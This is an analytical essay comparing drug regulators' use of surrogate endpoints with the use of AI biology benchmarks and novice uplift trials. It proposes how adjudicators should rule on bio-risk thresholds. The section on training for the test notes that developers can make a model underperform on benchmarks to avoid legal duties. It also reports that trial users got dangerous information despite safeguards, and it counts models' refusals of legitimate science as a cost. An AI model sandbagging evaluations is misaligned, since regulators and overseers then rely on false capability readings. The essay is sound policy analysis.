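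The FDA's advisers had voted 14 to 2 that the drug's risks outweighed its benefits. Marks withdrew the approval in February 2024. He wrote that even if the gain in progression-free survival were real, the survival result would outweigh it, because patients generally care more about living longer than about delaying progression.

### Aduhelm and the choice of marker

The dispute over the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm (aducanumab) was about whether to accept the marker in the first place. Aduhelm removes amyloid plaques from the brain, and the FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2021 because it considered this reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The agency's advisers and scientific staff had recommended against approval. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the FDA's statisticians had found no association between changes in amyloid and changes in patients' condition in the main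 trials.

The FDA often lacks outcome evidence when it approves a drug on a surrogate, but here several large trials had already shown that clearing amyloid did not reliably slow mental decline. To justify the approval, one had to believe that those trials had failed for another reason, such as the choice of drug or the stage of the disease. That was possible, but Genentech, Covis and Oncopeptides made the same kind of argument later in the process and lost.

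Three FDA advisers resigned in protest. Aduhelm's list price was $56,000 a year, and it could have cost Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, tens of billions of dollars a year. Medicare then set a stricter condition than the FDA had, agreeing to cover drugs of this class approved on a surrogate only for patients in randomised trials that measured meaningful clinical outcomes. Aduhelm later left the market before the FDA had to rule on a confirmatory trial.

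In 2016, the FDA had also overruled its advisers and staff to approve eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. It based the approval on a small trial that showed a small rise in a muscle protein, and later approved three similar drugs on the same marker. The Federation of American Scientists found that no completed study had confirmed a benefit for any of them. Approving one drug on a weak marker can lead to more such approvals, because the next company will expect the same treatment.

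### Early access and unproven drugs

Supporters of accelerated approval argue that patients with fatal diseases can't wait for survival data. A myeloma patient who ran a foundation for others with the disease wrote to the FDA in defence of Pepaxto. She wanted patients to decide for themselves whether its possible benefits were worth the risks. The International Myeloma Foundation also asked the agency to keep the drug available to a subgroup of patients while another trial ran.

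Shorter trials may also produce more drugs. Institute for Progress cites a 2015 study of private research spending on cancer. The FDA relied on short-term surrogates for 92% of approvals in blood cancers and 53% in solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment than solid tumours. The researchers estimated that each year cut from the time to market raised investment by 7 to 23%. Blood cancers differ from solid tumours in other ways that might attract money, so surrogates probably explain only part of the 112% difference.

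Critics reply that early approval is provisional only if someone later checks whether the drug helps patients. The Institute for Progress, which wants more use of good surrogates, concedes that cancer drugs approved on surrogates typically stay on sale even when later trials show no gain in survival. It also cites a 2024 review of 37 surrogate markers used in trials for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22, the reviewers found no published meta-analysis linking effects on the marker to effects on patients. Of the other 15, only 3 had consistently strong associations.

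The number of withdrawals is a poor guide to how many approvals later proved justified. *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval* (Tobolowsky and Butler, 2024) reports that Pepaxto's was only the third withdrawal the FDA had ordered in the 31 years since the accelerated approval rules began. That count leaves out drugs that companies gave up under pressure, such as Pfizer's leukaemia drug Mylotarg, which failed its required trial, and drugs that nobody had properly tested. The FDA gave midodrine, for low blood pressure on standing, accelerated approval in 1996 and proposed to withdraw it in 2010, when the drug's benefit had still been neither confirmed nor refuted. After a hearing was requested, the agency instead invited comments on how to run the trials needed to verify that benefit.

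Patients who want early access to drugs also have a reason to want withdrawal to be easy. In Vivo Blog (2011) asked how many FDA officials would approve a drug on a surrogate if removing the drug later would take "an act of God." If withdrawal is slow and humiliating for the agency, cautious officials will demand survival data from the start, and patients will wait longer.

### The 2022 reform

After the Avastin hearing, its presiding officer, Karen Midthun, said it had taken "tremendous resources and time". Pink Sheet's *Avastin’s Legacy May Be Quicker Withdrawal Process For New Approval Pathways* (2011) reported that she wanted any new approval route to include a faster way to withdraw approval. The Makena case then took much longer. The preparations alone, including disputes over documents and the questions for the advisers, lasted more than a year.

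In December 2022 Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA), which shortened the procedure for withdrawing approval and eliminated hearings like the three-day one Covis had. The FDA must now give the company notice and an explanation, a meeting with the Commissioner or a stand-in, and the chance to appeal in writing. The stand-in must not have taken part in the proposal or work under anyone who did. The FDA must also invite public comments and publish its replies. It has to convene outside advisers only if the company asks and they have not already considered the issues.

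The new procedure did not apply to Makena, because the FDA had already started that case. Pepaxto was the first drug to go through the new procedure.

| Drug | Approved | Later trial's results | FDA proposes withdrawal | Final decision | Time from proposal to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avastin (breast cancer) | February 2008 | November 2009 | December 2010 | November 2011 | 11 months |
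| Makena | February 2011 | 2019 | October 2020 | April 2023 | 30 months |
| Pepaxto | February 2021 | May 2021 | July 2023 | February 2024 | Under 8 months |

The last stage was faster for Pepaxto, but 26 months passed between the trial results and the formal proposal, longer than in either of the other cases. Oncopeptides caused part of the delay when it asked the FDA in October 2021 to withdraw the drug, then changed its mind three months later. FDORA's new appeal procedure does not change this earlier stage, when officials have a disappointing result but have not yet decided to act on it. Pepaxto is also only one case, too few to show how fast the procedure will usually be.

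### Burden of proof, interim status and subgroups

All three rulings placed the burden of proof on the company. In Pepaxto's case, neither the benefit in delaying progression nor the apparent harm to survival was statistically significant, but Marks gave the company no credit for the benefit and counted the harm heavily against the drug. This was consistent because Oncopeptides had to show that Pepaxto was safe and effective. The FDA never claimed to have proved that the drug killed people, but the company had not shown that it was safe, because the confidence interval allowed a 44% increase in the death rate.

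A drug's approval stands until the FDA makes its final decision. The agency's *Questions and Answers about Avastin* explains that it could not remove the breast cancer use immediately because it first had to offer Genentech a hearing. This favours the company, and Covis kept its approval for two and a half years after the FDA proposed to end it. The agency can still act in the meantime. Within three months of seeing the OCEAN results, it had restricted all trials of Pepaxto and warned patients and doctors of the increased risk of death. Oncopeptides stopped selling the drug that October at the FDA's request, so few patients took it during the long wait for a ruling.

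Once the FDA has ruled against a drug, it has not let the drug stay on the market while the company looks for better evidence, though the company can run another trial and apply again. Withdrawal covers only the disputed use, so Avastin remained on sale for other cancers, and doctors could still prescribe it for breast cancer on their own judgement.

Claims that a drug works in some subgroup failed every time. An FDA official told the Pepaxto advisers that the agency had used subgroup results only when the overall result was positive. Marks nevertheless examined Oncopeptides' best example, patients aged 75 and over who had never had a stem cell transplant. Those on Pepaxto lived about four months longer than those on pomalidomide. But there were only 70 of these patients, and by chance the sicker ones were on pomalidomide. Of the pomalidomide patients, 46% had high-risk genetic changes, compared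 with 27% on Pepaxto, and 65% had reduced kidney function, compared with 41%. They had also had a median of three earlier treatments, compared with two. Randomisation balances a whole trial fairly well, but it is much less reliable at balancing a small subgroup chosen afterwards.

The FDA was less strict about populations when the evidence favored withdrawal. OCEAN's patients had received two to four earlier treatments, but the drug was approved for people who had received at least four. Marks applied the result to the approved group anyway. This is reasonable if the company has to prove its case, since Oncopeptides had no controlled trial in the more heavily treated group. A critic could still say that the FDA gave little weight to a population mismatch when the mismatch favored the company.

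European regulators, by contrast, kept the drug on the market for patients who had already had at least three treatments. Patients who had received a transplant could take it only if their disease had stayed under control for at least three years afterwards. That limit was close to one of the subgroups that Oncopeptides had put to the FDA. Marks replied that he could apply only American standards to the evidence before him.

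## Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

In all three cases where the FDA ordered a withdrawal, early evidence had made a drug look better than later trials did. The benchmark made o3 look dangerous, and the later trial made it look safer. An adjudicator who distrusts benchmarks as the FDA distrusts markers, without allowing for this difference, could end up less careful than the FDA.

### Who gets hurt when the marker misleads

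When a marker wrongly suggests that a drug works, patients take a useless or harmful drug. The risk is real: *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) notes that many accelerated approvals never become full approvals after trials with clinical endpoints. A regulator who distrusts markers asks for an outcome trial first, which protects patients but makes some of them wait longer for a good drug.

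Distrust of surrogate endpoints protects patients from bad drugs, but the same distrust of biology benchmarks would loosen control over AI. An adjudicator who distrusts a high score and waits for a trial to confirm the danger leaves the model unrestricted in the meantime. If the developer acts on the score and it turns out to be misleading, the developer has restricted a harmless model.

A low score is a closer parallel to CAST than a high score is. Encainide's defenders could point to calmer heart recordings, and a developer can point to a model that fails a biology test. Both results are reassuring, and people may die if they are misleading. So an adjudicator should treat low scores with all the scepticism that the drug record justifies. If a high score predicts uplift poorly, that is a reason to look for better evidence, but it doesn't show that the model is safe. Raman and colleagues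 explain that drug trials are so elaborate because they have to establish safety, and someone who wants a model cleared is also claiming that it is safe.

This reversal also occurs in medicine, where some markers are used to predict harm, such as a delay in the heart's electrical recovery. If one of these markers wrongly indicates harm, patients lose a safe drug.

False alarms also have downsides. In his post for METR, Righetti counts models' refusals to answer legitimate scientific questions among the downsides of safeguards, and expects this problem to grow as models become more useful to scientists. He thinks developers can reduce it by introducing safeguards early and refining them with customer feedback.

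### From benchmark to attack

CAST counted deaths, the outcome patients feared. Even the best uplift trial measures something much further from the feared harm, because nobody can run a trial of real attacks. Adjudicators have to rely on a chain of substitutes instead. The first is the Virology Capabilities Test, on which the latest models score 55 to 61% when they work alone, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The next two are the trials by Zhang and colleagues and Hong and colleagues.

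| Link | What testers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Models alone on the virology test | 55 to 61%, against 22% for experts |
| Computer task | Novices on the same test | 28% with models, 5% with the internet alone |
| Laboratory task | Novices completing the core steps with a harmless virus | 5.2% with models, 6.6% with the internet alone |
| Attack | Nothing | Forecasts only |

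People seem to get less help from models at the bench than at the computer, though this comparison is rough because the models differ from row to row. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* draws the same conclusion. We can't infer from this trend that models would hardly help with an attack, because an attacker would also have to do much that the trial left out, such as obtaining materials. Some of that work is research and planning, where models may help more than they do at the bench. Other parts may be harder than anything in the trial. The virologist Michael Imperiale told Hindustan Times that producing a deadly agent takes more than putting viral genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus.

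Specialists disagree about how much a lack of laboratory skill protects against misuse. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that people learn biology as they learn plumbing or surgery, by failing repeatedly beside someone experienced. Even pipetting (transferring small, exact volumes of liquid) can take a student more than 50 attempts. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defence.

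Active Site's trial provides some evidence for each side. So few novices passed the pipetting task at first that on the second day the investigators added an easier standard for moving on to other tasks. By the end, about 80% had met the original standard without a teacher. Many also managed cell culture, which people traditionally learn from a mentor, though few managed cloning or virus production. Many capable people therefore seem able to learn basic bench skills in weeks, but the trial can't settle whether the same is true of harder skills.

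A planned study at the University of Virginia should test whether protocols that score well on paper also work in the laboratory. UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026) describes how about 150 students of biology and related subjects will write or correct laboratory protocols, using either a frontier model or web search. A partner company will score the protocols and then try to carry them out, without knowing which group wrote them. If the high-scoring protocols also work, adjudicators will have more reason to trust trials that grade only written plans. But the company will do the bench work, so the study can't show whether the students could have followed their own protocols.

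### Forecasts of an outbreak

For the step from laboratory to attack, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the people who had predicted the trial's result to estimate the probability that in 2028 a human-caused outbreak would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion of damage. Parry and colleagues report a median answer of 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

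Most forecasters had expected far more uplift than the trial found, yet nearly half of them did not change their view of the risk. Most did think that success at the trial's tasks was closely related to success at building an influenza virus, and they lowered their forecasts of novices' ability to do such work more than their forecasts of an outbreak. Presumably they thought an outbreak depends on much besides ability, such as whether anyone capable wants to cause one.

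Parry and colleagues also asked about hypothetical results from a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. If 25% of the model group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, a fivefold uplift, the median risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half the participants succeeded, it rose to 1.3%. The risk rose less than proportionally, to 2.3 times its starting level with five times the success and 4.3 times with ten times the success.

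Part of the reason may be that the institute's definition includes laboratory accidents, to which novices with AI models would probably add little. If accidents account for half of the original 0.3%, the risk from everything else would rise from 0.15% to 0.55%, almost fourfold. Even the smaller multiple matters, because adding 0.4 percentage points to the chance of losing $1 trillion raises the expected loss by $4 billion in one year, about 2,000 times what the trial cost.

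These estimates are guesses, because the event is too rare to check them against. In the first survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more. The second set of answers was much closer together, but by then the forecasters had seen each other's estimates as well as the trial's result, so imitation may explain some of the agreement.

An adjudicator should therefore use a trial, whether positive or null, to revise the estimate of what novices can do substantially and the estimate of the risk of an attack much less. How much the trial matters for the ruling depends on the wording of the threshold. A laboratory trial is close to direct evidence if the threshold concerns what novices can build, but no uplift trial comes near to settling the question if it concerns the probability of mass casualties.

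### Trials that outlast the models they test

Flecainide is the same molecule today as it was in 1989, so CAST's result still applies to it. AI models change quickly. Developers launched four frontier models while Active Site's trial was running. Participants got some newer models, but they got Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before the trial ended.

According to Righetti's post for METR, developers typically have a few days to a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release. An eight-week trial can't fit into that gap, even if the testers have spent months preparing it. Cost is the smaller problem, since two such trials a year would cost $3.8 million ($1.9 million each), which several developers could share.

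Righetti doubts that being able to rerun a benchmark on every new model makes it much better value than a trial. Benchmarks were useful largely because they showed that models were still worse than experts, and models now seem to overtake experts on most benchmarks within months. For periods when regulators need constant evidence, he suggests a continuous trial, with new participants joining as new models come out.

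Because developers replace models quickly, old null results lose more of their value than old positive ones. If a model helped novices last year, a more capable successor probably will too, but a successor may also help where the older model failed. Stronger safeguards could make the successor less helpful, though an adjudicator shouldn't assume that they do without testing them. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with dangerous uses, despite the models' safeguards.

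The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues suggests that newer models would give novices better advice on cloning. But *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of how well models plan this kind of DNA work, found that frontier models can handle many of the separate operations without reliably combining them into a complete, workable design. The 2025 result may therefore be less out of date than the models it tested, at least for cloning.

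### Average volunteers and unusual attackers

The average result of a drug trial is useful to a regulator if the patients in the trial resemble those who will take the drug. People who might build a weapon are unlikely to resemble Active Site's volunteers, who received an hourly wage and a completion bonus. Some volunteers with access to models hardly used them, while the heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens (words or parts of words) in eight weeks.

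Suppose a model raises the success rate from 25% to 75% for the 5% of novices who are skilled and persistent enough to benefit, and does nothing for anyone else. Overall success would rise by 2.5 percentage points, which is well within the range that Active Site's trial left open. With a baseline of 6.6%, as in the internet group, a trial would need about 2,400 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting the difference. If testers could identify the 5% in advance, about 20 people in each group would be enough, but nobody has a reliable way to do that.

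Models may help knowledgeable people more. When a model fails on *BenchBench-Cloning*, its answer usually still reads like a complete, well-reasoned plan, and only someone who already understands the experiment can see the mistake. Asking the model several times makes it more likely that at least one plan is sound, but this helps only someone who can tell which one. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. The benefit probably shrinks again for people who can already do the work, since they need little help.

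So when the threshold covers skilled or determined people, an adjudicator should be more hesitant to clear a model because its average effect was null. A positive average can also mislead. If the gains come mostly from weak participants who learn to do the easy tasks, the trial will show significant uplift even though nobody has come closer to doing the hard ones.

### Training for the test and learning to use the model

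Developers can train a model to do well on a particular benchmark, whereas a drug doesn't change when researchers choose a marker to measure. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 studies of benchmark flaws. Two recurring complaints were that developers game the results and that test material ends up in training data. The review also cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on one reasoning benchmark. Questions from biology tests could end up in training data too, because a few of Zhang and colleagues' participants found questions from two of the benchmarks posted online in full.

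Commercial pressure of this kind pushes scores up, which makes a high score somewhat less alarming. But once a high score brings legal duties, the developer benefits from a low one. According to Eriksson and colleagues, the EU's AI Act already uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and developers can make a model underperform. An adjudicator should therefore ask how the developer stood to benefit from a score, and be most suspicious of a low score that would spare it a legal duty.

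People can also get better at using a model after its release. Hong and colleagues expect novices' skill at getting help from models to change as the models become more familiar, though their own trial showed little sign of fast learning. Nobody knows how much people will improve, but the prospect is a reason for an adjudicator to put less weight on a null result as time passes, even if the model stays the same. In his METR post, Righetti concludes that developers should start building safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because safeguards take months to build.

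### Why benchmarks still need testing

Despite these differences, AI developers can learn from drug trials. The differences concern who gets hurt by a mistake, how long a result stays valid and whom it describes. They give no reason to rely on a substitute measure that nobody has tested against the outcome it stands for. If anything, the case for testing is stronger in AI, because a benchmark that predicted uplift well last year may not do so for the next generation of models.

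The statistical method also works outside medicine. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies trial-level association to changes in AI products, with an automated score as the marker and the effect on real users as the outcome. The paper tests this on 183 experiments from an archive kept by the website Upworthy. The measurements were precise, but the scores predicted the effects on users so poorly that the paper's decision rule required testing every change on real people.

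He also shows how noise can make a good score look like a bad one. In his example, the true R² between a change's effect on the score and its effect on users is 0.6. Only 80% of the variation in the measured score effects is real, and only 50% of the variation in the measured user effects, so the R² in the data falls to

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

Laboratory trials with only a handful of successes are very noisy, so a weak link between benchmark scores and measured uplift does not show that the scores are worthless.

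Schultzberg says his strongest assumption is that the next change comes from the same population as the past ones. New generations of models and training towards the benchmark both make that assumption doubtful. Once people approve or reject changes on scores alone, they stop collecting the data that would reveal a problem. He proposes testing a random sample of those changes on users anyway. In biology, this would mean occasionally running a laboratory trial on a model that had already been cleared because of its low score, and such a trial would probably be hard to fund.

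## How an adjudicator should rule on conflicting evidence

Adjudicators will often have to rule before anyone has run the trial that would settle the question. They can take it in this order:

1. Fix the exact claim and the threshold.
2. Fix who has to prove the claim, and how strong the proof has to be.
3. Audit each piece of evidence and weigh it accordingly.
4. State the probability that the model has crossed the threshold.
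5. Compare that probability with the costs of a false alarm and a false clearance.
6. Choose a remedy and a date for reviewing it.

An adjudicator should start with the claim, because one who starts with the evidence can pick whichever reading of the threshold gives a convenient answer. The FDA was open to that complaint in the Avastin case because there was no agreed minimum gain.

### The claim and the burden of proof

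Under OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a model has "High capability" in biology if it could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, obtain and deploy a known type of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the world-leading specialists whom even a well-funded team would need to develop a new type.

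"Meaningfully" and "significantly" don't specify a number, so the adjudicator has to supply one. A usable claim also specifies the people, the task, the comparison and the version of the model. The cases below use the claim that the model without its safeguards at least doubles, compared with the internet alone, the share of people with some science education but no laboratory training who can complete the core steps of building a virus. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial is close to direct evidence on that claim. It is weaker evidence on CB-1, which also covers deploying the weapon, and almost no evidence on CB-2.

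The burden of proof determines who loses when evidence is missing, and the standard of proof is how probable the claim has to be. Drug companies have the burden in FDA cases. An AI developer is also best placed to produce evidence, since it has the model, the test logs and the money, but it has a reason to be selective. McCaslin and colleagues note that Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. They suggest that developers give details that are too dangerous to publish to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in their report. A treaty panel could use the same arrangement to avoid circulating the details among dozens of governments.

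If the law or treaty already sets a standard of proof, the adjudicator has to apply it. Otherwise, the adjudicator can set one based on the harm a wrong ruling would cause.

### Weighing each piece of evidence

The direction in which a flaw biases a result matters as much as the size of the bias. If people in the control group secretly used AI, a null result becomes less convincing, but a positive one becomes more convincing because the model group did better despite the contamination. Poor elicitation has the same effect. Graders who know which participants had a model are a bigger problem for a positive result than for a null one.

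*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sorts flaws by the conclusion they undermine. If a trial's outcome measure is poor, higher scores don't establish that people became more capable. A trial whose groups weren't comparable can still show what happened, but not what caused it. The adjudicator should therefore ask which conclusion a flaw weakens, since a flaw is rarely a reason to discard the whole trial.

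Someone independent should also rerun the analysis from the raw data, as the FDA did for Pepaxto. *Principles and Guidelines* cites a finding that about a quarter of articles contain non-trivial coding errors, even in fields that require authors to share their data and code.

Overlapping evidence should count only once. In his post for METR, Righetti notes that many benchmark scores seem highly correlated across subjects, so five high scores on biology tests are much less than five times as informative as one. He thinks trials may be "first among equals", but still wants policymakers to look at all the other evidence.

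The adjudicator should then state a probability, because "we cannot rule it out" could mean 2% or 60%, and these may call for different rulings.

### What probability is enough

Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, A the cost of a false alarm and C the cost of a false clearance. If the adjudicator finds the threshold crossed, the finding is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)A. If the adjudicator clears the model, the expected cost is pC. Finding the threshold crossed is the cheaper choice when

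(1 − p)A < pC,

which rearranges to

p > A / (A + C).

The bar depends only on how harmful a false clearance is relative to a false alarm. If a false clearance is nine times as harmful, the bar is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If the two are equally harmful, it is 50%, the "more likely than not" standard of ordinary civil courts.

The cost of a false clearance is the harm that the duties would have prevented, which is less than the whole harm of an attack. Suppose a model that crosses the threshold adds $4 billion a year in expected losses, about what the forecasters' answers implied for a fivefold uplift. If safeguards would prevent half of that, a false clearance costs $2 billion a year. If a false alarm costs $200 million in blocked research and lost sales, the bar for imposing the duties is a probability of 0.2 / 2.2, or about 9%, that the model crosses the threshold. The 50% reduction and the $200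 million are invented, and an adjudicator would need evidence for both.

The bar also depends on the remedy. Suppose unnecessary filters on biology questions would do 1 unit of harm, and unnecessarily blocking the model's release would do 9. If either remedy would prevent 9 units of harm when needed, the bar is a 10% probability of need for the filters and 50% for blocking the release. If the probability is 30%, the adjudicator should order the filters and allow the release.

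### Four cases

In these cases, the adjudicator sets the probability at 60% for a high score and 10% for a low one before looking at any trial. These starting points are judgements, because nobody has run enough trials to calibrate them.

| Evidence | Before the trial | After the trial | Ruling at a 10% bar | Ruling at a 50% bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score, precise null | 60% | 4% | Not crossed | Not crossed |
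| High score, imprecise null | 60% | 39% | Crossed | Not crossed |
| Low score, sound positive trial | 10% | Up to 64% | Crossed | Crossed if the effect is large |
| High score for a new model, precise null for its predecessor | 60% | 32% | Crossed | Not crossed |

**A high score and a precise null.** The trial's whole 95% confidence interval lies below a risk ratio of 2. If the model really doubled people's success, a trial would give such a result at most 2.5% of the time. If the model had no effect, a large enough trial would give it 90% of the time. The probability falls to

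(0.60 × 0.025) / (0.60 × 0.025 + 0.40 × 0.90) = 4%.

The adjudicator should clear the model at either bar. The high score was a reason to expect that people could do more with the model, and the trial has now tested that expectation. But the ruling depends on a good audit. If there is a one-in-five chance that the participants used the model so badly that the trial was uninformative, the probability rises to 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 60%, or about 15%, and the model fails at the 10% bar.

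OpenAI's o3 and the other models in Hong and colleagues' trial had high scores but an imprecise null result. The trial's counts were 0.42 times as probable if the models roughly doubled success as if they had no effect, which lowers the probability of a doubling from 60% to 39%. Adjudicators who agree on every fact in the trial can still rule in opposite ways, depending on how they weigh the two possible errors. One who thinks a false clearance is nine times as bad as a false alarm should find the threshold crossed, while one who thinks the errors are equally bad should clear the models.

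An adjudicator using the 10% bar would clear the models only if their initial probability that the threshold had been crossed was below about 21%, and one using the 50% bar would find it crossed only if theirs was above about 70%. If both started anywhere between those figures, the two would still disagree, because they weigh the harm of each kind of error differently.

If a model scores low on a benchmark but people did better with it in a well-run trial, the benchmark probably missed something. With 80% power and a 5% error rate, a significant result raises a 10% probability of uplift to 64%. Some of that 64% covers uplift smaller than a doubling, but even if half of it does, the remaining 32% is well above the 10% bar. At the 50% bar, the adjudicator should find the threshold crossed only if most of the confidence interval lies above a doubling. Otherwise, it is worth waiting for a second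 trial by different testers.

**A high score for a new model and a null for its predecessor.** Suppose the old trial was precise, which is the best case for the developer. If the reasons people failed with the old model still apply, the probability for the new one is 4%. If they no longer apply, the old trial is irrelevant and the probability stays at 60%. An adjudicator who considers the two possibilities equally likely arrives at 32%. To get below the 10% bar, they would have to be about 90% sure that the old reasons still hold. That would be hard to justify for successors to the 2025 models, since Rodriguez and colleagues traced many of the cloning failures to bad advice that newer models no longer give.

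### Provisional rulings

When the probability is 32% or 39%, a good trial could easily reverse the ruling, so the adjudicator should make it provisional. The duties apply at once, the developer must submit the model to a trial by a fixed date, and its result binds both sides.

The adjudicator should approve the margin, the task, the model version and the number of participants before recruitment begins. If the margin is a doubling of the success rate and 6.6% of people succeed at the task unaided, the trial needs about 620 people in each group for a 90% chance of clearing a harmless model. If 30% succeed unaided, it needs only about 100 in each group, not many more than Active Site recruited. The testers should therefore look for a task that about a third of novices can do alone but that still includes the skills in dispute.

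The duties end if the whole interval lies below the margin, and the finding becomes final if the whole interval lies above it. If the interval includes the margin, the duties continue. The developer may then pay for more participants, but the testers have to add the new data to the old, because otherwise a developer could repeat the trial until it got a lucky result. For a model exactly at the margin, each separate trial has a 2.5% chance of wrongly clearing the model, so five trials have about a 12% chance of doing so at least once.

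If the developer misses the deadline, the duties should stay in force. The deadline also has to apply to the regulator, which could otherwise prolong a provisional ruling by never approving a trial design. A reasonable default is for the duties to lapse if the regulator causes the delay and doesn't fix it within a set time.

Righetti's proposal for trials about every six months would make these deadlines easier to meet. He thinks testers can now work faster than Active Site did without losing rigour. With a standing programme, the adjudicator could assign a disputed model to the next trial, and the developer would not have to build a laboratory study from scratch.

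His proposal is more lenient than a provisional ruling, because developers would keep releasing models between trials and tighten safeguards only if a trial found a problem. In the METR post, he accepts that this could mean a few months of higher risk, which he thinks may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. He excludes cases where nobody can roll back the release, the stakes are too high to accept even for a few months, or the gaps between trials are long.

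The cost rule shows why reversibility matters so much. Suppose both errors would cost the same over two years, so the bar is 50%, and a trial will report in six months. Ordering the duties now risks a false alarm that lasts only six months, at a quarter of the cost. If the developer controls the model, a false clearance also lasts only six months, and the bar stays at 50%. But if the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, and a false clearance has its full cost. The bar then falls to

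0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 20%.

If a false clearance is nine times as harmful as the opposite error to begin with, the same calculation lowers the bar from 10% to under 3%. A high score is therefore enough reason to hold back the weights until the trial results are in, unless the adjudicator has other strong evidence that the model is safe.

For models that stay under the developer's control, applying the duties immediately still seems better than waiting. If developers have built the safeguards in advance, as Righetti recommends, switching them on for six months is a fairly small burden.

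### Hormones in beef and the WTO

The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (1994) requires a government to have sufficient scientific evidence to maintain a food safety measure. Article 5.7 makes an exception when the evidence is insufficient. The government may then restrict a product provisionally, based on the information available, but it must seek the information needed for a more objective assessment and review the measure "within a reasonable period of time".

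A dispute over beef tested this article. The European Communities (EC), the EU's predecessor in trade law, had banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. After the WTO ruled against the ban, the United States and Canada imposed trade sanctions. In 2003 the EC adopted a new directive that banned the use of one hormone, oestradiol, definitively and five others provisionally, and it argued that the sanctions should end. A WTO panel found that both bans broke the rules. The Appellate Body reversed those findings in its 2008 *Continued Suspension* reports.

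The WTO Appellate Body held that scientific controversy does not by itself make evidence insufficient. A government can still assess the risk, and it may rely on a minority view from a qualified and respected source. Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement, which allows provisional measures, is for gaps in the evidence that prevent a sufficiently objective assessment, and it still requires some evidence of a risk. For AI, a high benchmark score would meet that requirement, but the bare possibility of danger would not. An adjudicator should make a ruling provisional only because of a specific gap that a trial could fill, not just because experts disagree.

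The Appellate Body also considered when new evidence unsettles an old assessment. The EC had cited a hormone test, 100 times as sensitive as the older ones, that found much less natural oestradiol in young children than scientists had assumed. Any hormones from meat might therefore matter more for them. The panel noted that nobody had yet validated the test, and it demanded a "critical mass" of new evidence that called the "fundamental precepts" of earlier knowledge into question. The Appellate Body rejected this standard as too strict and held that new evidence only has to cast doubt on whether the old evidence still allows an objective assessment.

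The same standard is also appropriate when a null trial predates the model in question. The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues raises this kind of doubt about the 2025 result, and that doubt is enough for a provisional ruling even without proof that newer models help novices.

The Appellate Body also criticised the panel for surveying the experts and siding with the majority or with the best-argued opinion. The panel should have reviewed the EC's assessment by checking that its science came from a respectable source and that its reasoning was coherent and supported its conclusions. A treaty panel that reviews a national regulator's restriction on a model could do the same. But a panel that must itself decide whether the model crossed the threshold can't defer to anyone, and should give a minority view only as much weight as its evidence supports. The treaty should state which of these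 jobs the panel has.

The choice of experts can also undo a ruling. The Appellate Body found that the institutional affiliations of two of the panel's scientific experts had compromised the panel's impartiality. Panels ruling on AI evidence will find such conflicts hard to avoid, because few organisations do this kind of testing. SecureBio, for example, helped run Active Site's trial, took part in the later reanalysis and tested ChatGPT Agent for OpenAI. A panel should settle objections to its experts before they give evidence.

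Open-ended provisional measures can leave a dispute unresolved. Five years after the EC adopted its directive, the Appellate Body found that it could not complete the analysis, so it did not rule on whether either ban was lawful. According to a WTO news item (2008), the EC welcomed the ruling as giving governments more room to act under scientific uncertainty, although its exports still faced sanctions. "A reasonable period of time" sets no fixed deadline, so a provisional ruling on an AI model needs a calendar date and a stated consequence for missing it.

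### How developers have decided

OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, on 17 July 2025, while Active Site's trial was still running. OpenAI treated it as "High capability" in biology although the evidence was mixed:

| Test | Result for ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | No better than earlier models, but above the average human score of 40% |
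| ProtocolQA, with open-ended answers | OpenAI's best result yet, but below the median expert's 42% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Above the 63% that marks the 80th percentile of PhD experts, but below the experts' consensus score of 80% |
| Ten very hard biology questions that depend on literature searches | 4 correct, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3 |
| Fifteen hard questions from the Virology Capabilities Test | It failed them, as o3 usually had |

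Seven outside experts also each spent three to five hours with a version without safeguards. They thought it could significantly help people with laboratory experience, but expected inexperienced users to need practical skills and judgement of their own. Some of the model's errors could have caused even a semi-experienced person to lose months of work.

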